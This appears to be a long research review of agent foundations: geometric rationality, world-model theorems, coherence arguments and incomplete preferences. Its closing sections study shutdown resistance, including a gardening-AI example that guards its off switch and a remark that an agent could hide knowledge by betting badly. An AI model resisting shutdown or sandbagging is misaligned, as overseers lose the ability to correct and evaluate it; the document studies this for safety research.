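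Where the boundaries between hypotheses are drawn can matter more than the choice of average. Suppose an agent can guess the combination to a lock, with a penalty for mistakes, or wait until someone reveals it. If every combination is a separate hypothesis, guessing the matching combination is best under each one, so an agent using Thompson sampling keeps guessing and never waits. If the agent treats the combination as random within a single hypothesis, it sensibly waits. An ordinary average over hypotheses has the same problem, as noted in the discussion under *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*. Garrabrant doesn't give a general procedure for drawing these boundaries, and without one the theory doesn't determine what an agent should do.

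### Changing the average is not enough

Some critics think the idea rests on a confusion. A commenter on the 2024 LessWrong post *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility* argued that utility is by definition the function whose ordinary expectation an agent's behavior maximizes, so taking its geometric expectation would make no sense.

StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, worked out what changing the average does for a single agent. Take any continuous, strictly increasing function *f*, and define the *f*-expectation of a quantity *V* as

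$$M_f[V]=f^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(V)]\big)$$

This is the ordinary expectation if *f* leaves numbers unchanged, the geometric expectation if *f* is the logarithm, and the harmonic expectation if *f*(*V*) = −1/*V*. StrivingForLegibility proved that an agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if it can be represented as maximizing such an expectation. Setting *V* = *f*<sup>−1</sup>(*U*) converts an ordinary utility function *U* to the corresponding *V*.

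For example, suppose someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If we assign a value of 1 to A and 4 to C, then the value of B must be 2.5 using the ordinary average, 2 using the geometric average and 1.6 using the harmonic average. All three sets of values represent the same preferences.

The translation works for positive numbers. StrivingForLegibility expected it to extend to zero in the geometric case, but that seems doubtful. An outcome worth 0 would make any gamble that includes it worth 0, however small the outcome's probability, and this violates the continuity axiom.

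The result rules out one way of extending expected utility, since no single type of average in this family can produce a strict preference for the coin flip over both paperclips and staples. Taking the geometric average over people and then over outcomes doesn't help either, because it is the same as averaging once over all the pairs. The agent violates independence only when it mixes two types of average, as Garrabrant's model does by taking ordinary expectations first and then combining them geometrically. The model still takes the usual expectation of each utility function, which also answers the commenter's objection.

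### Building agents out of bargains

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, posted in December 2025, tries to turn Garrabrant's philosophical essays into a design for an agent. It starts with two expected utility maximizers that bargain, then adds more members and gives them unequal voting power. The resulting team acts as a single agent.

The reconstruction also derives Kelly betting from Thompson sampling. It treats the agent as having one part that wants to bet on heads and another that wants to bet on tails, with votes in proportion to the two probabilities. If the agent had to stake everything on one side, it would choose at random with those probabilities. When it can divide its money, it does so in the same proportions, and the parts trade with each other to avoid making opposing bets. If the chance of winning is *p* and a winning dollar earns *b* dollars, the remaining stake is *p* −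 (1 − *p*)/*b* of the agent's wealth, which is the standard Kelly formula. For the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, this is 0.2.

The attempt to build larger groups exposes a problem. Garrabrant hoped that it wouldn't matter how people are grouped, as it doesn't for the Kelly bettors. But suppose two teams with scores *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> bargain, and would score *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> without a deal. They maximize

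$$(s_1-b_1)(s_2-b_2)=s_1s_2-b_2s_1-b_1s_2+b_1b_2$$

If all the members bargained together as one large team, they would maximize only *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>, so the two procedures can choose different plans. The appropriate fallback for a large team is also unclear, since some members might leave and form their own team.

The reconstruction then goes beyond Garrabrant by trying to replace expected utility maximizers with parts that only count something in the world. For instance, a system that keeps body temperature at 98.6°F could be a bargain between one part whose score is the temperature and another whose score is 197.2 minus the temperature. The product of the two scores is highest at 98.6. The bargain fails below 0 and above 197.2, where one of the scores is negative. That is harmless for a human body, but the same construction would need new limits for every quantity an agent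 regulates.

Garrabrant also proposed that evolution may have inclined people toward geometric rationality, since Kelly bettors eventually hold almost all the money. This resembles a selection theorem, and the Kelly criterion was already on Wentworth's list. But the betting result applies to wealth that multiplies from round to round, and it doesn't show that evolution would favor fairness between a person's conflicting preferences. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* (2022), Garrabrant calls the evolutionary case "far from sound".

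## Does competent behavior require a world model inside?

Geometric rationality describes how an agent should average over its beliefs, so it assumes the agent has beliefs. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behavior may not need any internal model. He thought a robot could react directly to what it senses, because the world is its own best model. In the last few years, researchers have proved several theorems that count against this view, at least for agents competent at a wide range of tasks. How much they count against it depends on what it means for an agent to contain a model.

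### What the Good Regulator theorem proves

In "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (1970), Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but it proves a much weaker result than the one they claimed.

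A regulator sees the state of a system and reacts, and the state and the reaction together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count the regulator as successful if the outcome is as predictable as possible. A regulator might sometimes react to the same state in two ways. If the reactions lead to different outcomes, always choosing the better one would make the outcome more predictable. If they lead to the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary. So the simplest successful regulator always reacts to the same state in the same way.

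Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as a model of the system. By that standard, the garden controller with two stored rules could count as a model of the weather. In a desert, a controller that never opens its valve would also count as one, because the bed would always be parched, making the outcome perfectly predictable. Another LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, concludes that the main theorem is correct but trivial. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen in mathematics.

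Wentworth then looked for conditions under which the best regulator has to build a model. He proposed an information bottleneck, which forces the regulator to compress its observations before it knows what it will have to do.

With the owner's original scores, opening the valve is better whenever the chance of rain is below 50 percent. A controller that records the weather for a season and then deletes the records has to remember only whether rain is more likely than not on each kind of morning, which takes one bit per kind. But suppose the owner won't reveal what she has planted until the records are gone. Opening the valve might be worthwhile for cacti only if the chance of rain is below 5 percent, and for ferns whenever it is below 90 percent. To choose well whatever the threshold turns out to be, the controller has to remember the probability itself.

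Wentworth showed that if the possible tasks vary enough, a regulator that performs as well as possible with as little memory as possible must store what its evidence implies about the system, which is a model in the ordinary sense. But the theorem covers only perfect regulators with minimal memory, and real agents neither perform perfectly nor use minimal memory. The more recent theorems also vary the task until the agent's choices reveal a probability, but they allow mistakes and put no limit on memory.

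### Coping with a changed environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must know to keep performing well when its environment changes. The setting is a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. The decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis, and the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. Changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it, or making such a change with a certain probability. The agent knows what has changed but has no chance to practice.

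They proved that for almost all such diagrams, the best policies for all these changes determine the full causal model of everything that influences the utility, both its arrows and its probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable affects how uncertain the utility is but not its average.

The proof adjusts the probability of a change until the agent's best action switches. Suppose rain follows 10 percent of clear mornings, and we tell the controller that someone will make it rain with probability *q* by seeding the clouds. The overall chance of rain is then *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.1. This reaches 50 percent when *q* is 4/9, or about 44 percent, so a perfect controller stops opening the valve at that point. An observer who knows the score table can calculate the original 10 percent from the value of *q* at which the controller switches.

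The model has to be causal because the agent must respond differently to different changes. If a leaf covers the sensor and makes every morning look cloudy, a controller that relies only on the correlation between "cloudy" readings and rain will let the plants dry out. To handle this case, the controller must represent that the sky causes the reading and that the reading doesn't cause the rain.

For imperfect agents, the recovered probabilities are approximate. Their error grows in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small, and the method may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how errors in the recovered causal links and probabilities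 varied with regret.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect that less robust agents would still reveal part of the causal model. The theorem also excludes any agent whose actions change the situation it will face next, such as a controller whose watering affects tomorrow's soil. Richens and Everitt think this restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

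### A bet on a hundred tries

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Everitt and two colleagues, covers agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states under a given action never change.

The agent receives a goal and acts on it without randomizing. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach this state, then reach that one in the next step", or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving any goal up to some depth is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, an agent with a δ of 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

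Suppose we want to know how often a moist bed dries out after a day without water. We give the controller a goal with three parts:

1. On the first day, shut the valve to bet that the bed will dry out at most *k* times in 100 tries, or open it to bet on more than *k* times.
2. Get the bed moist, leave the valve shut for a day, and see whether the bed dries out.
3. Repeat the second part until there have been 100 tries.

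The controller achieves the goal if its bet is right. We ask about *k* = 0, *k* = 1 and so on, and note its first action each time. A competent controller bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is close to 100. Suppose it bets on "more than 29" when *k* = 29 and "at most 30" when *k* = 30. The procedure subtracts one half from the switching point, 30, and divides by the number of tries, 100, to get an estimate of 29.5/100 = 0.295.

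This works because a perfect controller switches at the median number of times the bed would dry out. Under the binomial distribution, it switches at 30 only if the true probability is between about 0.296 and 0.306, so the estimate is off by about 0.01 at most. A less competent controller may switch too early or too late, but the error is limited. Even if δ is 0.5, a switch at 30 means the true probability is between about 0.28 and 0.33.

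The general bound is simpler but looser. If *p* is the true probability, *p̂* the estimate and *n* the number of tries, the proof guarantees an error of at most

$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}$$

for a version of the estimate that skips the subtraction of one half. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 100, this is 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for one with a δ of 0.5. Each try takes two subgoals and the bet takes one, so the agent has to be competent at goals of depth 201.

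Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers all the transition probabilities, which is enough to simulate the environment. As long as δ is below 1, the estimates become as accurate as we like if the agent can handle long enough goals. Even an agent that often fails must therefore know its environment well if it can pursue very long goals at all.

However, the agent can ignore rare events. If the valve jams once in a thousand openings, 100 openings have a 90 percent chance of producing no jams. A perfect controller therefore bets on "at most 0 jams" from the start, and the procedure gives an estimated jam rate of zero.

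### Why one-step goals reveal so little

Now suppose that every goal concerns only the result of the next action, such as "the bed is moist tomorrow". The best controller has to pick the action that makes this most likely, but it doesn't need the probability itself. Opening the valve is right whether it raises the chance from 80 to 90 percent or from 10 to 20.

Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, put no limits on any single transition probability. They consider environments in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

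An agent can need a world model even if it doesn't plan far ahead. The 2024 theorem concerns single decisions, and Wentworth's controller might also act only once. In both cases, the agent's choices reveal probabilities because the odds or the payoffs vary. In the 2025 setting, the agent either succeeds or fails, so its choices depend on exact probabilities only when the goal is long.

The controller's task is so narrow that its two stored rules give an observer little information about the weather. Someone who knows the owner's score table and assumes the rules are the best ones can infer that rain follows more than half of cloudy mornings and less than half of clear ones, but can't infer the actual figures, 70 and 10 percent.

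### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The average errors include:

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
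|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked fairly well because the agents did well on average.

Longer goals barely help when the agent has trained for only 500 steps. This is probably because the procedure measures what the agent believes, and a poorly trained agent is wrong about its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem also holds for an agent that is competent only by the standards of its own world model, and that the procedure then recovers that model.

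The agents in this experiment already had a world model, because they learned explicit estimates of the transition probabilities and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a known model from an agent's choices alone, but not that competent agents develop world models. A stronger test would use agents that had learned to act without an explicit model.

### Average performance, memory and modularity

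The 2025 theorem assumes competence at every goal, which the agents in the accompanying experiment lacked. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent's regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible chance of success, is low on average over the bets. It also allows the agent to randomize its choices. Nayebi presents the results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense.

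The proof starts from a single bet. Suppose one side wins 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. An agent that picks the worse side 17.5 percent of the time wins 63 percent of the time, which is 10 percent less than if it always picked the better side. So a regret of at most 10 percent on this bet means the agent picks the worse side at most 17.5 percent of the time. If the sides are almost equally good, the agent can choose either without losing much, so its choice reveals little.

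To estimate a transition probability, Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of betting on "more than *k*" for every *k* from 0 to *n*, subtracts one half and divides by *n*. If the agent always switches at 30 out of 100, the sum is 30 and the estimate is again 0.295. With a convenient choice of a free parameter in the proof, the average error over all transitions is at most about

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n}+1.5\,\bar\delta$$

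where δ̄ is the average regret, leaving out a small term that shrinks like 1/*n*. With an average regret of 2 percent and 10,000 tries, the bound is about 0.047.

The second term doesn't shrink as the goals get longer. An agent with an average regret of 2 percent might fail completely on 2 percent of the bets, and these could all concern the same part of its environment. An agent can therefore satisfy the more realistic assumption of low average regret and still be seriously ignorant about something important.

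Nayebi also considers agents that can't see the full state of their environment, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. Different hidden states can then look the same, so the agent's choices may not determine the underlying probabilities. But low regret still requires memory. A cloudy morning looks the same after a month of drought as after a week of rain, but after the drought the soil is drier and the plants are less likely to survive another dry day. If enough of the bets depend on this difference, a controller that does well must distinguish the two histories in its memory.

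Other results concern how the agent organizes its information. If the tasks fall into separate blocks, low regret favors informational modularity. If the environment switches between regimes, such as a wet season and a dry season, the agent needs a lasting internal variable that tracks the current regime. Nayebi compares such variables to basic functional components of emotion. If two agents have almost no regret and their memories make no unnecessary distinctions, those memories must distinguish the same situations, though they may encode them differently.

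The modularity result supports Wentworth's hope that selection explains modular systems, but it assumes the tasks are already modular. It also concerns information, so it doesn't show that a neural network would keep the blocks in separate groups of neurons.

None of this shows whether the agent knows what would have happened had it acted differently. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines whether a bed wilts. In one garden, the bed wilts on heads whether the valve is open or shut. In another, it wilts on heads if the valve is shut and on tails if the valve is open. In both gardens, the bed wilts half the time with either valve setting. But if the bed wilts with the valve shut, opening the valve would have saved it only in the second garden. Nayebi uses a case like this to show that even exact knowledge of every action's effects isn't enough to determine what would have happened under a different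 action.

### Agents that randomize

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem. Cifuentes, working at Altair's research group Dovetail, wanted to know whether randomness could let an agent succeed without learning its environment. Randomness sometimes lets an algorithm work with less knowledge of the problem. For example, a randomized test for prime numbers relies on simpler mathematics than the corresponding deterministic one.

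It can't, as long as δ is less than 1/2. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses its bets by coin flip and then carries out the tries always has a 50 percent chance of being right, which is at least half of the best possible chance. Such an agent would count as competent at these bets with a δ of 1/2, but its choices would reveal nothing about the probabilities.

Below that limit, the error for *n* tries is at most

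$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

With *p* = 0.3, *n* = 100 and δ = 0.2, this is about 0.081, compared with 0.051 for an agent that doesn't randomize. So randomizing weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it.

Cifuentes also strengthens the theorem by requiring competence at far fewer goals. The total number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but the agent only needs to be competent at those that offer a choice between just two sequences. The error then shrinks roughly as log *n*/*n*, where *n* is now the depth. A further extension covers partially observed environments, though Nayebi notes that the goals must still be about things the agent can observe.

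Cifuentes presented this work in a series of talks by Dovetail fellows in early 2026. The announcement, *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, also lists Winter Cross's "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured" and a talk by Margot Stakenborg on world models. Cross's title suggests a result even closer to the agent structure problem, but both talks are unpublished and the announcement doesn't describe any results.

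### Recovering a model without finding one

All of these procedures treat the agent as a black box. They show that its choices contain the information in a world model, but not that it has a component that stores one.

A lookup table illustrates the difference. The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. To handle the bets on 100 tries, a table needs 101 one-bit entries for each transition, or 202,000 in all, plus 400 entries on how to get from each state to every other. If we query this table as we queried the controller, we find that it switches at 30. But the table only stores first moves that someone worked out in advance. It doesn't contain the number 0.295, and it never predicts anything.

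An explicit model would be much shorter than the table. It would need about 14,000 bits to store 2,000 probabilities to the nearest hundredth, plus a short planning program. The table also covers only one family of bets, and the number of possible goals is doubly exponential, so a table for all of them is infeasible. Altair's limit on a policy's length would therefore rule out a table once the agent has to be general enough.

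But excluding tables doesn't prove that whatever remains has a separate world model. Flint's planning algorithm, which keeps no overall beliefs in any one place, could also pass the tests if it ran for long enough. An observer could then recover the garden's climate from its choices. To rule this out, researchers would need a theorem that combines performance with limits on length and computing time.

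Richens and colleagues claim that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, but say explicitly that they haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan. They have a good answer to the suspicion that the procedure itself supplies the model. The betting procedure involves no training and is the same for every agent and environment, so the information about the probabilities must come from the agent's choices. By contrast, researchers who look for models inside neural networks often train a second program to translate the network's activity into facts about the world, so it can be unclear which of the two contains the knowledge.

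Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, go further and treat the model as part of an observer's interpretation. They note that many simple artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model, and argue that an observer can still interpret any agent that succeeds at regulating something as having beliefs about its environment. On this view, whether the model is really inside the agent may be the wrong question, though it is still the one that matters to an engineer who wants to find and edit a network's beliefs.

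For other purposes, a recoverable model would be enough. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a capable agent's world model to check whether its plans are safe, which doesn't depend on how the agent stores the model. But this method is hard to scale. We could find each switching point with about seven questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, so the test environment would take about 14,000 questions. Even fifty garden beds can have about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> joint states, far too many to ask about one by one. The method also requires the agent to try to win its bets, so an agent could hide what it knows by betting badly.

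### What competence has to include

The 2025 theorem is a strong argument against Brooks for fully general agents, but a weaker one for robots that are good at a few tasks, which were his main examples. The theorem's goals are bets on how often something happens, so being good at them almost amounts to knowing the probabilities. One could therefore object that the theorem nearly assumes its conclusion. The objection has some force, because an agent could be very useful without ever handling a bet on a hundred repetitions. But the theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, and an agent that can pursue every long goal must be able to handle these bets too.

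The theorems also leave most of the agent structure problem unsolved. They don't show that the agent must have a planning module or a separate representation of its goals. In the 2025 setting, the agent is given its goal, so the theorem doesn't show whether training would produce an agent with goals of its own.

Finally, the 2025 theorem and Nayebi's version of it for fully observed environments assume that the agent can always return to any earlier state. This excludes irreversible mistakes, such as connecting the valve to the tank of weedkiller. The controller can't undo the connection and try again 99 times, so no bet of this kind would show whether it represented which tank was which.

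## Is expected utility the right foundation?

The theorems about world models use an agent's success rate or average utility to measure its performance. The five frameworks differ more on this measure than on anything else. Causal influence diagrams require a utility node, but the notation doesn't justify including one. Kosoy accepts expected utility and builds on it. Wentworth began by dropping the completeness axiom and replacing the single utility function with several. Garrabrant drops the independence axiom, so that an agent can prefer a lottery to each of its outcomes.

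### Kosoy's "nonproblem"

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls expected utility a "nonproblem". Kosoy thinks objections to individual axioms miss the point. A coherence theorem shows that a few natural assumptions lead to a fairly narrow mathematical object, and she counts this as evidence for expected utility. She doesn't expect a watertight proof, and asks what one would look like. She gives more weight to how much people have built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning theory.

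Critics often say that people have no utility function. Kosoy suspects that much of the research behind this claim wouldn't replicate. She also points out that people who learn about their own irrational habits tend to change them, which suggests that the habits come from noise or limited computing power rather than their preferences. This argument is convincing for mistakes that people regret, but less so for violations of the independence axiom, which people often don't regret.

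She would take an objection seriously if it came with a demonstrably better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve. She accepts that some departures are useful, such as infra-Bayesianism, Nash bargaining and quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its best few options instead of taking the best. But these came from work on particular problems, and she says they can all be rewritten in terms of expected utility. For example, infra-Bayesianism's worst-case rule becomes a game against an opponent called Murphy, who picks the least favorable probabilities. Rewriting keeps the old mathematics available but doesn't change the behavior, so the merged paperclip and staple AI still strictly prefers a coin flip to either outcome.

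The success of these theories is good evidence that expected utility helps researchers analyze systems with a stated objective. It is weaker evidence that a capable system must have an objective, because most of the theories assume one.

### Does anything force completeness?

Alignment researchers have often used coherence theorems to predict that advanced AI systems, which won't waste resources, will act like expected utility maximizers and may therefore resist being shut down. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none showing that other kinds of agent must waste anything:

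- The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems show which axioms are equivalent to maximizing expected utility. They don't show that an agent loses anything by violating them.
- Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain only beliefs.
- The complete class theorem covers policies that no other policy dominates, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

The title relies on a strict definition of "coherence theorem". The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is one in the broader sense, but it assumes that preferences are complete, so it can't be used to prove that they are.

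The remaining arguments for the axioms use money pumps, which are sequences of trades that make an agent worse off by its own standards. Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but three of those arguments assume the fourth axiom, completeness, so most of the dispute is about completeness.

As with Wentworth's market, a gap in an agent's preferences differs from indifference because a small bonus may not settle the choice. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg.

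### A contract over pizza

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with gaps have a reason to close them. David and John share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Their scores include:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't agree on how anchovy compares with either. Suppose they expect to start with mushroom on 20 of the next 100 evenings and be offered only a switch to anchovy. On the other 80, they expect to start with anchovy and be offered only a switch to pepperoni. John vetoes the switch to anchovy, and David vetoes the switch to pepperoni.

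They could agree in advance to give up their vetoes. If both did so completely, David would lose out, because he would give up anchovy too often. So they randomize. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter, which they settle by a draw when they sign. The expected results are:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
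| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| Randomized contract | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

The contract leaves the expected number of anchovy pizzas unchanged and replaces 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, so both gain. Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities exist whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If no such trio exists, a utility function already describes the agent. They conclude that only complete preferences are stable.

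Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and they list several weak points. The argument requires David and John to agree on how common each offer will be. If David expected 10 evenings of the first kind and 90 of the second, he would expect to lose 2.5 points under this contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might get around such disagreements. David and John must also bargain successfully and be able to make the contract binding. Finally, the two plan ahead when they sign but ignore the future when they trade, which is odd unless someone else designed their preferences.

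### Planning ahead instead

Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the short-sighted vetoes cause the loss, not the gaps. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

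Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can use probabilities. Suppose John and David have mushroom, and accepting anchovy brings a 50 percent chance of a later offer of pepperoni, which they would take. Accepting is then worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John, while keeping mushroom is worth 1 to David and 2 to John. Accepting is better for David and no worse for John, so the rule requires it. If the chance is only 40 percent, accepting is worth an average of 2.6 to David and 1.8 to John. John would do worse than with mushroom, so the rule allows them to accept or refuse.

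Another commenter thought keeping mushroom was still a mistake in the second case, because accepting leads either to pepperoni, which the pair prefers to mushroom, or to anchovy, which the pair doesn't rank below mushroom. Thornley replied that anchovy is still worse in one respect the agent cares about, and that the commenter's stricter standard can make an agent prefer each of four options to the next and the last to the first. I find his reply persuasive against that standard, but it shows only that preference gaps are permissible, not that agents will keep them.

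Gustafsson has since argued for a different limit on gaps in preferences. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two closed boxes contains mushroom and which contains anchovy, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent may be unable to rank the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it should still prefer the left box, because that box offers the same chances of mushroom and anchovy plus a dollar. An agent can obey this principle without ranking mushroom against anchovy.

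Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives the most formal defense of gaps. Petersen proves that an agent using a rule similar to Thornley's never follows a dominated plan, even under uncertainty. Petersen also considers whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick hay arbitrarily, which makes its path predictable from then on but doesn't give it a preference for hay. Petersen shows that some gaps always remain when the agent doesn't foresee its future choices.

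This answers the claim that an agent with gaps in its preferences is exploitable, but it doesn't address every worry about safety. An AI could still arbitrarily pick a plan that includes disabling its off switch and stick to it, even if another plan was equally acceptable at the start.

### Gaps as a safety feature

Thornley defends gaps because he wants to use them to keep AI systems shutdownable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews his 2024 theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under assumptions that include transitivity and a weakened independence axiom, an agent will prevent the press if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and cause the press if it expects to achieve more by being shut down.

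Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. He proves that such an agent, if it also meets some other conditions, maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose a gardening AI is equally likely to run for one day or ten. It can tend 8 plants in one day or 80 in ten. If it guards its off switch, it will tend one fewer plant either way, but its chance of running for ten days rises to 99 percent. An ordinary expected utility maximizer guards the switch, which raises its expected total from 44 plants to about 78. Thornley's agent compares 7 plants with 8 for a one-day run and 79 with 80 for a ten-day run. Guarding is worse in both cases, so it leaves the switch alone. It still maximizes expected utility in most respects, and the gaps in its preferences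 concern only how long it runs.

Gaps in an agent's preferences may be hard to maintain. In his exchange with Wentworth, Thornley conceded that an agent with a gap has no clear reason to keep it, since filling it in wouldn't lead to any choice that the agent now opposes. He called this a serious limitation.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives up continuity. It makes obeying a shutdown instruction infinitely more important than the AI's task, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobedience. But with such a strict priority, even a one-in-a-billion difference in the risk of disobedience would outweigh everything else the AI does.

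### One bet, several answers

A bettor with $100 can stake any share of it at even odds. She knows only that her chance of winning is between 0.45 and 0.7.

If she settles on a chance of 0.6, she bets as she would on Garrabrant's coin, staking everything to maximize expected money or $20 to maximize the geometric expectation. Under the worst-case rule, she assumes a chance of 0.45 and stakes nothing.

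Long-run selection isn't a decision rule, and its result depends on the true chance of winning. This table shows what each bettor would have after 100 rounds, with a fourth bettor who maximizes the geometric expectation at 0.7:

| Bettor | Stake each round | 45 wins | 60 wins | 70 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected money at 0.6 | Everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Geometric at 0.6 | 20% | $1.71 | $749 | about $43,200 |
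| Geometric at 0.7 | 40% | less than a cent | $78 | about $374,500 |
| Worst-case rule | Nothing | $100 | $100 | $100 |

A different bettor does best in each column. Selection favors geometric maximization only when the bettor's beliefs are roughly accurate, and in a bad enough environment it favors not betting.

The first two bettors differ only in their utility function, which is money for one and the logarithm of money for the other. The two geometric bettors differ only in their beliefs.

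The worst-case bettor differs in both her beliefs, which are a range of probabilities, and her decision rule, which uses the lowest probability in that range. With this rule, she would stake nothing under either utility function. The range alone doesn't determine her stake. If she used its midpoint, 0.575, she would stake everything to maximize expected money, or 15 percent to maximize the geometric expectation.

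She could also have the range but no rule for turning it into a decision. The expected result of a $20 stake is then anywhere from a $2 loss to an $8 gain, and she has no preference between betting and not betting. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms leads to a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one. Wentworth's committee would behave similarly if one member put the probability at 0.45 and the other at 0.7. The first would veto placing the bet. Once it was placed, the second would veto canceling it, whereas the worst-case bettor would cancel.

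A causal influence diagram looks the same in all these cases, with the stake and the result of the bet both leading to a utility node. The modeler has to decide whether that node stands for money or its logarithm.

Selection also depends on whether risks are shared. The table assumes that the bettor's whole stake depends on one event each round. If she could split $100 into a hundred independent bets, each with a 60 percent chance of winning, staking everything would earn about 20 percent a round, compared with 4 percent for staking a fifth. Similarly, a plant species can do well if each seed takes a large risk of its own, but not if one drought can kill them all. So evolution could favor individuals that take gambles a lone geometric bettor would refuse.

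### Ideal agents and selected agents

Kosoy and Garrabrant mainly ask how an ideal agent should choose, while Wentworth's program asks what kinds of agents evolution, training and markets produce. An argument about one question doesn't automatically apply to the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives reasons of both kinds to expect utility maximizers: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, competition that removes agents that pay to trade in circles, and reinforcement learning, which trains agents on a numerical reward. But Levine warns that a trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal, especially in situations unlike its training.

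*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) argues that agents are under pressure to become coherent, which is easier to defend than the claim that every advanced agent must already be coherent. The strength of this pressure depends on the environment. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or gradient descent could fill in a short-sighted agent's missing preferences in advance. Thornley responds with the example of an agent that can't rank A against B. In half of cases, choosing B would later lead to an improved A, and in the other half, choosing A would later lead to an improved B. Whichever preference training adds, the agent misses an improvement half the time. If the split is 60 to 40, the right preference reduces this to 40 percent. Training therefore pushes the agent to complete its preferences only if one kind of opportunity is more common than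 the other, which will usually be true in practice.

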